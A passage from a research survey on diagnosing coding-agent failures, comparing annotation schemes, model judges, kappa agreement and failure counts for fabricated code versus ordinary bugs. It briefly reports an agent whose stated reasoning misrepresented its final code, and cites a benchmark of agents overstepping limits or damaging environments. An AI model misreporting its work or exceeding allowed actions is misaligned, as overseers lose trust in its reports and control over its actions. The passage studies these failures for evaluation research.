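As the `pil` example shows, a reference can resolve and still be wrong because the name belongs to something else. The same can happen inside a repository, where an agent may call a real function that doesn't do what the calling code needs.

A patch can also be incomplete even when it uses the right functions, like the earlier version of `active_user` that returned closed accounts. Every assumption a tool could extract from that code is true, so H(a, s) is empty. The function is wrong because it should return only active accounts, a requirement stated in the issue but not in any file in the repository.

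StateMirror checks preconditions, which must hold for a command to run. Whether a patch is correct depends on its postconditions, which describe what should be true afterwards, for example, that a closed account returns `None`. A tool can read most preconditions from the code, but someone has to supply the postconditions.

An agent can make a false reference valid by creating whatever is missing. In one Django run, StateMirror blocked a script that imported a nonexistent module, `repro_app`, and the agent then created the missing definitions. This did no harm in a temporary script. If an agent did the same in a patch by adding `find_by_email` to `Store`, the call would pass every lookup, but the new method might still repeat existing code or handle email addresses differently from the rest of the project.

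Fixing the errors that checkers find therefore improves the code less than the drop in errors suggests. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to fix faulty programs using Pyright's reports. For GPT-4's answers on DS-1000, the share of programs that ran without an error rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%.

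## How failures are diagnosed from an agent's trajectory

A checker such as StateMirror can find a missing name, but it can't show why a run failed. To find the cause, researchers read the trajectory, ask a language model to judge it, or compare the agent's actions with the reference patch. A human reader or a model judge can in principle distinguish fabricated code from an ordinary bug. Comparison with the patch mostly measures where the agent worked, so two very different mistakes in the same function can look identical.

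### Human annotation

An annotator reads what the agent saw, wrote and did in a failed run, then picks a cause from a list. To identify fabricated code, the annotator must check both the repository and the run. For `store.find(email)`, discussed earlier, that means searching every step before the call for output that contained `find`.

*AgentLens* (2026), a method for evaluating coding agents, describes grading long runs by hand as exhausting and error-prone, because the grader must read a long record and apply several pages of instructions for each run.

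For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging mark every error in 148 runs. The runs were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench and from GAIA, a web research benchmark. The annotators found 841 errors, or 5.7 per run. That rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because the team gave the coding agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke errors.

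*TRAIL* separates hallucinations into unsupported statements and a second kind, which covers invented tool results and false beliefs about what a tool can do. The terminal listings that Gemini made up in the astropy run would be the second kind. Other cases are harder to classify. In one run, the agent remarked that a variable holding a project's file tree did not seem to contain file paths. The annotation labels this an unsupported statement because the agent gave no evidence and did not look further. But *TRAIL* also has a category for misread tool output, which another annotator might reasonably have chosen.

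Annotators also usually know that the run failed, which can make an early step look more important than it was, as the restart experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

Researchers often have two people label the same runs and report how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose that two annotators sort 100 failed runs into "fabrication" and "other":

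| | B chooses fabrication | B chooses other |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses fabrication** | 5 | 5 |
| **A chooses other** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 runs. But each of them chose "other" 90% of the time, so they would often have agreed even if they had assigned labels at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, p_o is 0.90 and p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, which gives κ = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. The low value reflects real disagreement about "fabrication", since the annotators agreed on only five of the 15 runs that at least one of them gave that label. If each annotator had used both labels equally often, p_e would be 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would give κ = 0.80.

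In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for evaluating agents on reasoning tasks, two people labelled errors in the same runs and agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but their kappa was only 0.472. The scheme had 17 error codes, most of which presumably did not apply to any given run.

A perfect kappa would show that annotators apply the categories consistently, but not that the categories are the right ones. Suppose a scheme has a category called "wrong call" that covers both `store.find_by_email(email)`, where the method does not exist, and a call to a real method that returns the wrong record. Two careful annotators could agree on every run, yet their count of wrong calls would mix fabricated code with ordinary bugs. To check whether a category corresponds to a real cause, researchers need evidence from outside the labels, such as a search of the repository or an experiment that restarts the run.

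### Language models as judges

A language model can label thousands of runs and can be quite accurate when the question is narrow. The model Fan and colleagues used to label commands and failure stages closely matched three human annotators, with kappas between 0.858 and 0.980. Many of those labels only identified a command's purpose.

Judges do worse when the answer depends on the whole run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared three judges with human labels on 200 cases. The judges agreed strongly with the labels on specific checks, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track every action in a long log and work out the combined result.

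The *TRAIL* test was harder still, since the judge had to find each error in a run and give both its category and its location. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a joint accuracy of 11%. The test dates from 2025, and some of the runs were too long for the models to take in at once. Newer models can probably do better, but the result is a reason for caution about studies from that period that relied on a judge to locate errors.

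Two judges can also disagree. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled failures in six kinds of general agent task. Their agreement on the type of failure ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.64. These figures cover only failures that both models found and placed at roughly the same steps, so they leave out disagreements about whether and where a failure occurred. Human experts settled the conflicting labels.

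Human labels are an imperfect standard for evaluating model judges because annotators are not very consistent with each other on this task. In *AlphaDiana*, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the two annotators slightly better than they agreed with each other. Its average kappa with them was 0.538, and it matched one on 91.5% of decisions and the other on 84.5%.

A judge that sees only the trajectory also has trouble detecting fabricated code because, like the judges of single commands in the StateMirror comparison, it can't look up whether a name exists. It may recognise an invented method from an error message in the run, but it has to guess if the agent never ran the code.

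### Freezing a run at a risky step

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, made the judge's task easier by asking about one action at a time. (This team is different from the two under that name above.) They define a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, the history of the run or what the agent has just observed.

The team ran agents in six existing test environments, including SWE-bench, and looked for moments that tend to trigger such actions. They kept a moment only if the model's input contained enough evidence for a correct decision. Then they froze the full input and asked each model for the next action. This gave every model the same situation, whereas ordinary runs diverge after a few steps. To get more cases, the team had the model o4-mini write variations on some of them.

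The frozen moments fall into six risk settings:

- A person asks the agent something that its information does not cover.
- An action fails to change the environment as expected.
- The user's goal is impossible.
- The instructions are ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.
- The history contains repeated or failed actions.
- A pop-up appears.

SWE-bench supplied cases for the settings with poor instructions and flawed histories, alongside environments for web tasks.

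The judge, also o4-mini, gives 2 points to a faithful action, 1 to an incomplete one and 0 to a hallucinated one. In one office task, a colleague asked which department had organised a meeting, and the agent's input did not contain the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user and scored 2, while DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the engineering department and scored 0. A model scores 1 if, for instance, it keeps looking for a form field that does not exist, without inventing the field or reporting it missing.

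The hallucination rate is the share of frozen moments at which a model scores 0. Among models that completed the whole test, it ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives the range for the settings that drew on SWE-bench.

| Setting | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poor instructions | 20.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 49.3% (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| History with repeated actions | 22.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 59.1% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
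| History with failed actions | 18.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 40.4% (GPT-4o mini) |

These rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025 at moments chosen because they are risky. Most steps in an ordinary run carry no such risk, so the rate per step or per run could be far lower. The figures also include behaviour that involves no invented code, such as repeating a failed command.

The judge, o4-mini, is another source of uncertainty. It gave the same score as people in 75.6% of 160 cases. Two more runs, with some randomness in the judge's answers, matched its original scores in 84.9% and 81.9% of cases. Because the judge and people disagreed on about a quarter of scores, small differences between models mean little. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy but no kappa, so it is unclear how much of the agreement would occur by chance.

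### Two judges and an adjudicator

*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful procedure. Its framework, SWE-Touch, tests what happens when someone edits the project while the agent is working. A simulated user inserts a small, plausible change that conflicts with the correct fix and tells the agent to keep it. The team examined 526 runs in which a model failed a task it had solved without the interference.

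Two separate calls to GPT 5.5 labelled each run. Each call received the issue, the user's edit, the agent's later actions, the final code and the test results, but not the agent's name or the reference patch. Each had to cite and quote specific events to support every label. When the two answers differed, a third call reviewed them and the evidence, and could reject both answers.

| Label | Share of runs |
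|---|---|
| Keeps the user's conflicting code | 63.3% |
| Replaces it with other wrong code | 13.9% |
| Corrects only part of the problem | 11.6% |
| Works on unrelated code | 5.5% |
| Poor testing, another defect or insufficient evidence | 5.7% |

The judges had instructions to choose "insufficient evidence" instead of guessing. Without that option, a judge would have to assign a cause to every run, and the doubtful runs would look the same as the clear ones. At most 5.7% of the runs received this label.

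The instructions also prioritized code and test results over the agent's stated intentions. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly dismissed the user's messages as an attempt to manipulate it and wrote the correct fix for a bug in Django's forms. But it never removed the conflicting code that the user had inserted, so the final file contained the fix followed by three copies of that code. Someone who relied on Claude's reasoning would wrongly conclude that it had rejected the user's edit.

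The two calls chose the same main label for 494 of the 526 runs, or 93.9%. If both used the labels in roughly the proportions shown above, they would have agreed on about 44% by chance, giving a kappa of around 0.89. This is much higher than the agreement between Claude and Gemini in *BenchTrace*, but both calls here used the same model and instructions. If GPT 5.5 tends to misread a certain kind of failure, both calls will probably misread it the same way, and the adjudicator never reviews a main label on which they agree. The 93.9% therefore measures the judge's consistency but not its accuracy.

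### Comparing a run with the reference patch

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, avoid both human and model judgement when they first sort failures. Their tool, TRAJEVAL, checks how much of the code in the reference patch the agent reached. Let F\* be the set of files that the reference patch changes, and H\* the set of functions that it changes. The tool calculates three recall values:

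- **Search recall** = |F\* ∩ files the agent opened| / |F\*|
- **Read recall** = |H\* ∩ functions the agent saw| / |H\*|
- **Edit recall** = |H\* ∩ functions the agent changed| / |H\*|

It then goes through the values in order and assigns a failed run to the first stage where recall is below 0.5.

| Group | Condition | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Search recall below 0.5 | The agent missed the relevant files |
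| Read | Read recall below 0.5 | It opened the files but missed the functions |
| Edit target | Edit recall below 0.5 | It saw the functions but changed other code |
| Edit quality | All three at least 0.5 | It changed the right functions, but the patch is wrong |

Suppose that the `Store` class from the earlier example also has a `delete` method, and that `find` and `delete` both fail when an email address contains a capital letter. The developers fix this by calling `clean_email` in both methods, which are in the same file, `accounts.py`. An agent opens `accounts.py`, reads `find` and fixes it, but never looks at `delete`. Its scores are:

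- Search recall = 1/1 = 1.0
- Read recall = 1/2 = 0.5
- Edit recall = 1/2 = 0.5

None of these is below 0.5, so the run goes into the edit-quality group. Its patch fails because deletion is still broken, and the agent never read the method responsible. TRAJEVAL still counts the run as having reached the right place. With a threshold of 0.7, the same run would go into the read group.

Reference patches in SWE-bench Verified change 2.1 functions on average, so such cases may be fairly common. When Kim and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, the edit-quality group's share of failures fell by 10 to 14 percentage points for the stronger models, although it remained the largest group.

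### Results on 16,758 trajectories

The team applied TRAJEVAL to 16,758 runs by seven models with three harnesses. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified, a benchmark covering Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The table shows the share of failures in the edit-quality group for the five stronger models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, two versions of Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3-235B).

| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
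|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 65–69% | 21–33% |
| OpenHands | 61–68% | 28–34% |
| LiveSWEAgent (command line only) | 33–68% | 6–24% |

In 60–69% of their failures on SWE-bench Verified, these models edited the right functions but still got the change wrong. This main finding holds for SWE-Agent and OpenHands, but not on PolyBench, where the models more often missed the relevant files or functions. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of finding code in projects with several languages. The models' familiarity with SWE-bench's well-known projects might also contribute.

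A different method gives a similar result on SWE-bench Verified. Fan and colleagues used a judge that attributed 57–65% of the largest Nemotron model's failures to the writing of the patch. The match is only approximate because the models differ, but the two methods are unlikely to share the same errors.

TRAJEVAL counts only the changed functions as relevant, while *ContextBench* also counts the code they depend on. This difference explains why both findings seem to conflict with *ContextBench*, in which agents left much of the relevant code unread. When Kim and colleagues added direct callers and callees to TRAJEVAL's reference, it contained 11.7 times as many files, and almost all failures moved to the search group. An agent can therefore score well on TRAJEVAL without reading the helper it calls in the function it edits.

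The narrow reference can also penalise a valid alternative fix. Among 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the successful patches changed exactly the same functions in 93.7% of cases. But 106 successful runs, or 8.6%, had an edit recall below 0.8, and some of them fixed the bug in a different file from the one the developers changed. If an agent tries a sound alternative and makes a small mistake, TRAJEVAL may report that the agent failed to find the right code.

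### Failures after reaching the right code

Kim and colleagues then classified the 914 edit-quality failures from SWE-Agent's runs on SWE-bench Verified, this time including the two weaker models. They assigned labels using a fixed rule, based mainly on how much the agent's edits overlapped with the reference patch and how often it edited the relevant files.

| Theme | Type | Share |
|---|---|---|
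| Coherence collapse (39.7%) | Repeated edits that do not converge | 29.1% |
| | Nearly correct edit, later damaged | 10.6% |
| Semantic error (33.0%) | Wrong condition or branch | 18.6% |
| | Partial understanding | 7.3% |
| | Wrong API call | 4.0% |
| | Other wrong logic | 3.1% |
| Wrong function in the right file | | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix or missing edge case | | 7.9% |
| No edit despite reading the code | | 1.8% |

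In coherence collapse, an agent reaches the right code and then loses or overwrites its own progress. In one run, GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years. It edited the right file twice, each time with the wrong logic. Two more edits failed because they referred to text GPT-5 had already changed. It then stopped editing that file, and its final patch changed only an unrelated file. The run still counts as editing the right function because TRAJEVAL's procedure collects edits from the whole run, not just those in the submitted patch.

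In five runs, the agent wrote the developers' exact fix and later undid it. In one, Qwen3-32B was working on another Django task, where a check on text length should run only if the field has a maximum length. At turn 34, the agent added the missing condition. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same fix again, replaced a larger block of code and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug. Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on the earlier version with the fix from each of the five runs, and all five passed.

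These five cases are solid evidence that an agent can solve a task and then undo its work, but they make up only 0.5% of the 914 failures. Another 25 runs came close to the reference patch at some point. The researchers suggest saving any version that passes the tests, which would have preserved the five correct solutions. But the benchmark withholds the tests that confirm these fixes from the agent, so in ordinary use the agent would have to write equivalent tests itself.

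The broader figure of 39.7% is less certain, because small changes to the rule's thresholds moved it between 36% and 56%. The published rule also labels a run as repeated edits if it fits none of the earlier categories and contains at least three edits to the relevant files, without checking whether the agent overwrote anything useful. Long runs have more opportunity to reach three edits, which may partly explain why this type made up 10.5% of failures among the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% among the longest. The share of nearly correct edits that the agent later damaged stayed at 10–11% regardless of run length.

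A second researcher labelled 100 of the failures without seeing the rule's output. The researcher and the rule agreed on 90% of them when using three broad classes (kappa 0.80), and kappa was 0.68 with six categories. In all ten disagreements over the broad classes, the researcher saw coherence collapse where the rule did not, so the rule may undercount it. The check provides little evidence about small categories, because a random sample of 100 would contain only about four wrong API calls.

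### Why the comparison cannot identify fabrication

Two agents could each try to fix the earlier bug in `find` and `delete` by editing both methods. One might write `self.normalise(key)`, which is fabricated code and fails because `Store` has no such method. The other might write `key.lower()`, which is an ordinary bug because the method exists but leaves in the spaces that `clean_email` would remove. Both agents have a recall of 1.0 at every stage, so TRAJEVAL puts them in the same group.

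The more detailed labels don't separate them either. A failure is labeled "Wrong API call" when the agent's code and the reference patch call entirely different methods, whether or not the agent's methods exist. Since the developers called `clean_email`, both patches could receive this label. A run with an invented method could also receive a different label, such as repeated edits if the agent tried to repair the call several times. The 4.0% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of these failures that contain an invented call.

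Gemini's astropy run would probably fall into the edit-quality group too, because Gemini opened the right file and edited the right method. Gemini did not read the relevant part of `core.py`, but this would not lower any of its scores because the developers did not change that file.

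## How often fabrication occurs compared with ordinary bugs

Several research teams have sorted coding agents' failures into types and counted them. Most of their schemes have no category for fabricated code, so a patch that calls an invented method is counted under a label such as "wrong solution", along with patches that have ordinary bugs. The counts still help a reader judge how common fabrication is compared with ordinary bugs, but only if the reader knows what each team counted, which models it studied, and who chose the labels.

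### Counts from 2024 and 2025

In the earliest of these counts, from 2024, Yang and colleagues, the SWE-agent team, examined 248 runs in which GPT-4 Turbo had failed a task from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. GPT-4o sorted the runs into nine categories that the team had defined, and its choices matched the team's on 87% of a hand-labelled sample. It classed 52.0% of the runs as incorrect or overly specific implementations and 23.4% as repeated failed attempts to edit the code.

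SWE-agent's linter typically rejected edits for errors such as wrong indentation or an extra bracket, so the failed edits have little to do with invented code. They do show that older models had trouble with editing itself. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs had at least one failed edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

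Fabricated code could make up any part of the 52.0%, because a patch that calls a missing method and a patch with a reversed condition both count as incorrect implementations.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to harder tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run by six models, wrote a paragraph of reasoning and chose one label. The table below converts the published counts into shares of all failed runs.

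| Model | Failed runs | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Misuse of tools | Context overflow or loop | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 689 | 37% | 23% | 18% | 8% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 541 | 11% | 8% | 70% | 3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 533 | 11% | 3% | 5% | 51% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 712 | 19% | 30% | 39% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 789 | 33% | 26% | 28% | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 643 | 12% | 23% | 42% | 11% | 12% |

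Wrong solutions made up 11% to 37% of failures, depending on the model, although every model had the same tasks, harness and judge. The paper's table gives higher shares, such as 50.3% for Opus 4.1, because it divides by the number of runs that submitted a patch. GPT-5 submitted a patch in only 27.2% of its failed runs, so most of its failures have no final patch to check for invented code.

Some of the failures probably occurred because Deng and colleagues limited these runs to 50 turns and $2 each. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 17.6% of the tasks in these runs, but 42.7% in their main results, for which they mention only the turn limit. They also report 789 failures for GPT-4o on a set of 731 tasks, an unexplained discrepancy.

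Deng and colleagues define a wrong solution as a patch with valid syntax that is incorrect or incomplete, or that misses the core problem. In Python, a call to a missing method fits this definition. But their "syntax error" category covers changes that stop the code from compiling or running. A Go compiler rejects a call to an undefined function, so the judge could reasonably count the same mistake as a syntax error in a Go project, and so neither category alone gives an upper limit on fabrication.

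The benchmark also removes one source of mismatched names. When a task requires new classes or functions, its description includes the names that the tests expect, along with detailed requirements. Without the names and requirements, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The team attributes the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. The agents also lost information about what the code should do, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of naming alone. Still, on a benchmark without those names, some patches marked "incorrect" may differ from a correct one only in a function's name.

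### Causes that people labelled

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three tools had failed. OpenHands and a simple agent from Anthropic choose their own commands, while Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two human annotators read each case and could give it several labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.72 to 0.77. They recorded 342 failures in 25 subcategories.

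The team traced about 65% of the failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to problems with the environment, and concluded that most failures do not come simply from missing context. This is evidence against the idea that agents fail mainly because they guess at code they have not read. However, the flawed reasoning category is broad and includes agents that searched for a keyword from the issue and settled on the wrong file, which is partly a failure to look further.

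The stage at which failures occurred also varied by tool. Of the issues Agentless failed to resolve, 51.3% involved an error in finding the faulty code. For the two agents, about half of the failed issues involved an error in testing or revising the patch, a stage that Agentless lacks.

Two of the published examples rest on false details, and the scheme labels them differently. In the first, an agent had to pass security settings from Django to `psql`, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases. It extracted the settings correctly but passed them as command-line arguments instead of environment variables. Liu and colleagues label this "insufficient domain knowledge". The agent was wrong about an outside program, not the repository, so the patch falls just outside the definition of fabricated code.

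In the second example, Django had to cancel a user's password-reset links when the user's email address changed. The patch read the address from an attribute called `email`, but a Django project can give that field another name, which Django's `get_email_field_name()` method returns. In a project that uses another name for the field, the patch would find no address and leave the old links working, without raising an error. This bug's label is "specific case overfitting".

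In the scheme, the first label falls under mistakes in carrying out a repair, and the second under poor repair strategies. Both labels also cover mistakes that involve no false detail, so adding up the published categories would not give the number of fabrications. Finding that number would require rereading the 342 cases.

### Counts that include models from 2026

*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *RepoMirage*, presents a tool that builds software projects automatically. The researchers used it to create repair tasks in several languages for Linux and Windows, then tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They studied 100 failed runs to define 11 failure patterns, then used GPT-5.2 to classify all the failed runs.

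Edit loops, in which an agent alternates between edits and errors, accounted for less than 4% of failures. The team compares this with 23.4% for SWE-agent in 2024 and credits stronger models. That explanation is plausible, but the languages, most of the harnesses, the judge and the categories also changed. Li and colleagues also report a discrepancy of up to 20% between GPT-5.2's labels and manual ones. If that means 20 percentage points, the true share of edit loops could be well above 4%.

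Fewer edit loops would not imply less fabrication. An agent that edits more skilfully can insert an invented call cleanly on its first attempt.

Agents often failed to find the right files or lines. The scheme counts a run as a file localization failure if the agent did not view every file that the reference patch changes. This category would include an agent that skipped one of those files and invented its contents, but the count would show only that it missed the file. In another 5.9% of failures on Linux, the agent broke something that had worked before.

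Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, tested five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6) in conversation with a simulated developer who starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and reveals the requirements gradually. The best models solved about half of the 75 tasks when given full instructions at the start, but only about a quarter in conversation.

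GPT-5.5 then examined 287 failed runs and could give each run any combination of five labels.

| Label | Approximate share of labels |
|---|---|
| Technical bug despite understanding the requirement | One third |
| Forgotten requirement | One third |
| Misinterpretation or bad assumption | 14% |
| Requirement that the simulated developer never mentioned | 12% |
| New work that broke earlier correct work | Most of the rest |

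The 14% covers agents that misread a requirement or made an assumption instead of asking, so it does not measure fabrication. If an agent understood the request but called a function that does not exist, the definitions would place the run under technical bugs. The large share of forgotten requirements is probably due in part to the format, because an agent has more chances to forget a requirement when requirements arrive over many messages.

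None of these studies counts fabricated code in patches by models released in 2026. Shan and colleagues' check of Qwen3.8-27B comes closest for a newer model, but it covers commands the agent tried to run, not the code it submitted.

### When every wrong patch counts as a hallucination

In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (September 2026), Cai, Liu and colleagues found hallucinations in 72.7% of 812 repairs to Java programs by GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though this figure may not be a direct measure of fabrication. Two annotators labelled the repairs with a kappa of 0.82 and settled their disagreements with two colleagues.

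But the definition of hallucination includes every patch that fails to compile, fails the developers' tests, or passes them without doing what the developers intended. It therefore includes the version of `active_user` that returns closed accounts. The 72.7% is essentially a failure rate, measured with a stricter test of success than most benchmarks use.

In 45.9% of the hallucinated repairs, the model misidentified the cause of the bug, and in 18.5% it chose the wrong repair strategy. A model can make either mistake without inventing anything. The remaining 35.6% covers all other types, so it is not a count of invented code either. Sorting the uncompilable patches by error message would give a better count. Java code that calls a nonexistent method normally does not compile, so the messages would separate many false references from faulty logic.

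The conditions also differ from those of a coding agent. Each model answered in a single pass and could not search the project. It saw only the functions the developers had changed and, except in a baseline test, some of the project's tests. Hiding the rest of the project should encourage invented names. Showing the model which functions to change should make the cause easier to find, yet errors about the cause were still the largest group.

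Cai and colleagues also asked the models to name the tests that expose each bug, and the models named exactly the right set for only 23.0% to 40.9% of bugs. The models also had to predict which lines would run. Of the 44 poor predictions the annotators inspected, 39 involved branches such as `if` and `else`.

A wrong prediction of this kind is a mistake about how code behaves, but that code was in the model's prompt. A patch based on the mistake would therefore contain an ordinary bug rather than fabricated code.

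More accurate predictions generally went with better patches, but some patches passed the tests despite wrong predictions, and some failed despite accurate ones.

### One failure under four schemes

Gemini's failed run on astropy shows how much a failure's label depends on the classification scheme. None of the four teams labelled this run, so the table below is an illustration, not a published result. Its entries come from applying the teams' definitions to Surge AI's account of the run.

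| Scheme | What the labeller judges | Likely label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | The last 20 turns | Syntax error | Gemini's edits repeatedly broke the file's indentation |
| Liu and colleagues | The whole run, with several labels allowed | Non-progressive iteration | Gemini kept editing the same code without getting closer to a fix |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | The failed run, with several labels allowed | Technical implementation bug | Gemini understood the issue, but its code failed |
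| Terminal-Bench study | The decisive error and its cause | False premise | Gemini acted on an unverified belief about `BaseWriter` |

The first entry is the least certain. If the final version of the file could still run, "wrong solution" would fit better. Either way, the judge would probably miss the fabrication. Gemini spent 22 of the run's 39 turns on repairs, so the last 20 turns would be almost entirely failed attempts to fix the edit.

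Annotators could also disagree about which cause to assign under the second scheme. Gemini had not seen the relevant part of `core.py`, which suggests missing knowledge. But it kept its diagnosis after a TypeError contradicted it, which suggests flawed reasoning.

Only one of the four labels, "false premise," refers to the mistake that started the failure. It does not distinguish invented code from other mistakes, because it also covers the GPT-5 run that built a website in the wrong directory.

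### Why the figures cannot be combined

These figures shouldn't be averaged, because the teams counted different things. Suppose that ten runs fail. Nine contain one logic error each, and in the tenth the agent makes 12 calls to missing functions. False references then explain only one of the ten failed runs but make up 12 of the 21 errors, or 57%. Real data can be just as skewed. A small fraction of the SWE-agent runs that Shan and colleagues studied produced all the badly formed commands.

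Overlapping labels cause a similar problem. In *SWE-INTERACT*, bad assumptions and misinterpretations make up 14% of labels, but they would affect a larger share of runs if many runs have more than one label. At an average of 1.5 labels per run, for example, 14% of labels would correspond to 21% of runs.

The teams also looked at different points in a run. A judge that reads the end of a run tends to record the symptom, while an annotator who searches for the decisive error records what started it. The same failure in Gemini's run could therefore count as a "syntax error" in the first kind of study and a "false premise" in the second.

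The next table lists the main figures, with three from earlier sections for comparison.

| Figure | Unit | Models | What it can say about fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: 52.0% incorrect or overly specific | Failed runs | GPT-4 Turbo | Includes fabricated code, in an unknown proportion |
| Yang and colleagues: 23.4% failed edits | Failed runs | GPT-4 Turbo | Very little, since most concern the editing itself |
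| Deng and colleagues: 11–37% wrong solutions | Failed runs | Six models from 2024 and 2025 | Includes some fabricated code, while the rest may be under other labels |
| Liu and colleagues: 65% flawed reasoning, 25% missing knowledge | Causes of labelled failures | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Either cause can lead to fabricated code |
| Li and colleagues: under 4% edit loops | Failed runs | Six models, including GPT-5.5 | Nothing direct |
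| Raghavendra and colleagues: a third technical bugs, 14% bad assumptions | Labels | Five models, including GPT-5.5 | Invented calls would mostly count as technical bugs |
| Cai and colleagues: 72.7% hallucinations | Repairs, written in a single pass | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Little, because every wrong patch counts |
| Terminal-Bench study: 30.7% false premises | Failed runs | Seven model families, mostly from 2025 | Includes false beliefs that involve no code |
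| StateMirror study: 8.2 false calls per 100 commands | Commands in failed runs | Mostly fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models | Measures false references, but not in patches |
| TRAJEVAL: 4.0% wrong API calls | Failed runs that reached the right functions | Seven models | Mixes real and invented methods |

The tasks differ as much as the units. They range from well-known Python projects to single Java functions and long conversations, and the model can look up more in some settings than in others. A weighted average would mostly reflect the results of whichever team labelled the most runs.

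### The best-supported comparison

When agents repair Python projects, ordinary bugs appear to cause wrong patches much more often than names that do not exist. Several results suggest this, although no study measured the ratio directly.

*Beyond Final Code* comes closest to a direct count. In its data, failed imports and missing attributes that appeared during a run and again in the tests number fewer than one per 100 unresolved tasks. This count excludes false references in code the agent never ran, so the true figure is probably higher. In TRAJEVAL's classification, a wrong condition or branch was more than four times as common as a wrong API call, a category that includes calls to real methods. In the StateMirror experiment, blocking false calls before they ran resolved no additional tasks.

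In the 2024 study of hallucinated code by Zhang and colleagues, conflicts with facts or with the project made up 56.47% of the problems they labelled, which seems to contradict this pattern. But those models could not search the repository. An agent can also correct a missing name after an error message, while a wrong condition may reach the final patch without causing an error. If this explains the difference, agents may invent as many names while they work but remove more of them before they submit.

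Invented names account for perhaps a few percent of failed patches in this setting. Confidence in this estimate is low because it combines indirect counts from older models on familiar projects. The share could be higher in a private repository, where a model's guesses are less often right, or in code that the agent cannot easily run.

The counts give no usable estimate of invented behaviour. A count of missing names would leave out Gemini's astropy fix, for example. To measure invented behaviour, annotators would have to identify the assumption that made each patch fail, then search the trajectory to see whether the agent had read the relevant code.

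As models improve, fabrication could make up a larger share of the remaining failures even as the number of fabrications falls. This could happen if models learn to avoid faulty logic faster than they learn to check their assumptions.

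## What passing the tests does and does not show

In most counts of failure types, researchers looked for the causes of failed benchmark runs. They rarely inspected the runs that passed, although a patch can pass every test and still call a method that does not exist. A patch can also fail because the tests require a name that does not appear in the issue. Both errors can distort estimates of fabrication based on benchmark results.

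### What a test can expose

A test detects a false reference only if it makes Python run the line that contains it. Suppose that the hidden tests for `active_user` consist of a single check, in which `store` holds an active account under the address given:

```python
def test_active_user(store):
    assert active_user(store, "ann@example.com") is not None
```

The version that calls `store.find_by_email(email)` fails with an AttributeError. An invented import at the top of the file would fail even sooner, because Python runs those imports when it loads the file. But the following version passes:

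```python
def active_user(store: Store, email: str):
    user = store.find(clean_email(email))
    if user is None:
        store.log_missing(email)
        return None
    return user if user.active else None
```

`Store` has no `log_missing` method. Python looks up a method only when it reaches the call, and the test never uses an unknown address. The first user who mistypes an address will get an AttributeError.

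Tests that run every line can still miss behaviour that the agent invented. The call `store.find(email)` wrongly relies on `find` to normalise the address, but it returns the right account here because the test address is already in lower case. A test needs an address with a capital letter or a stray space to expose the mistake.

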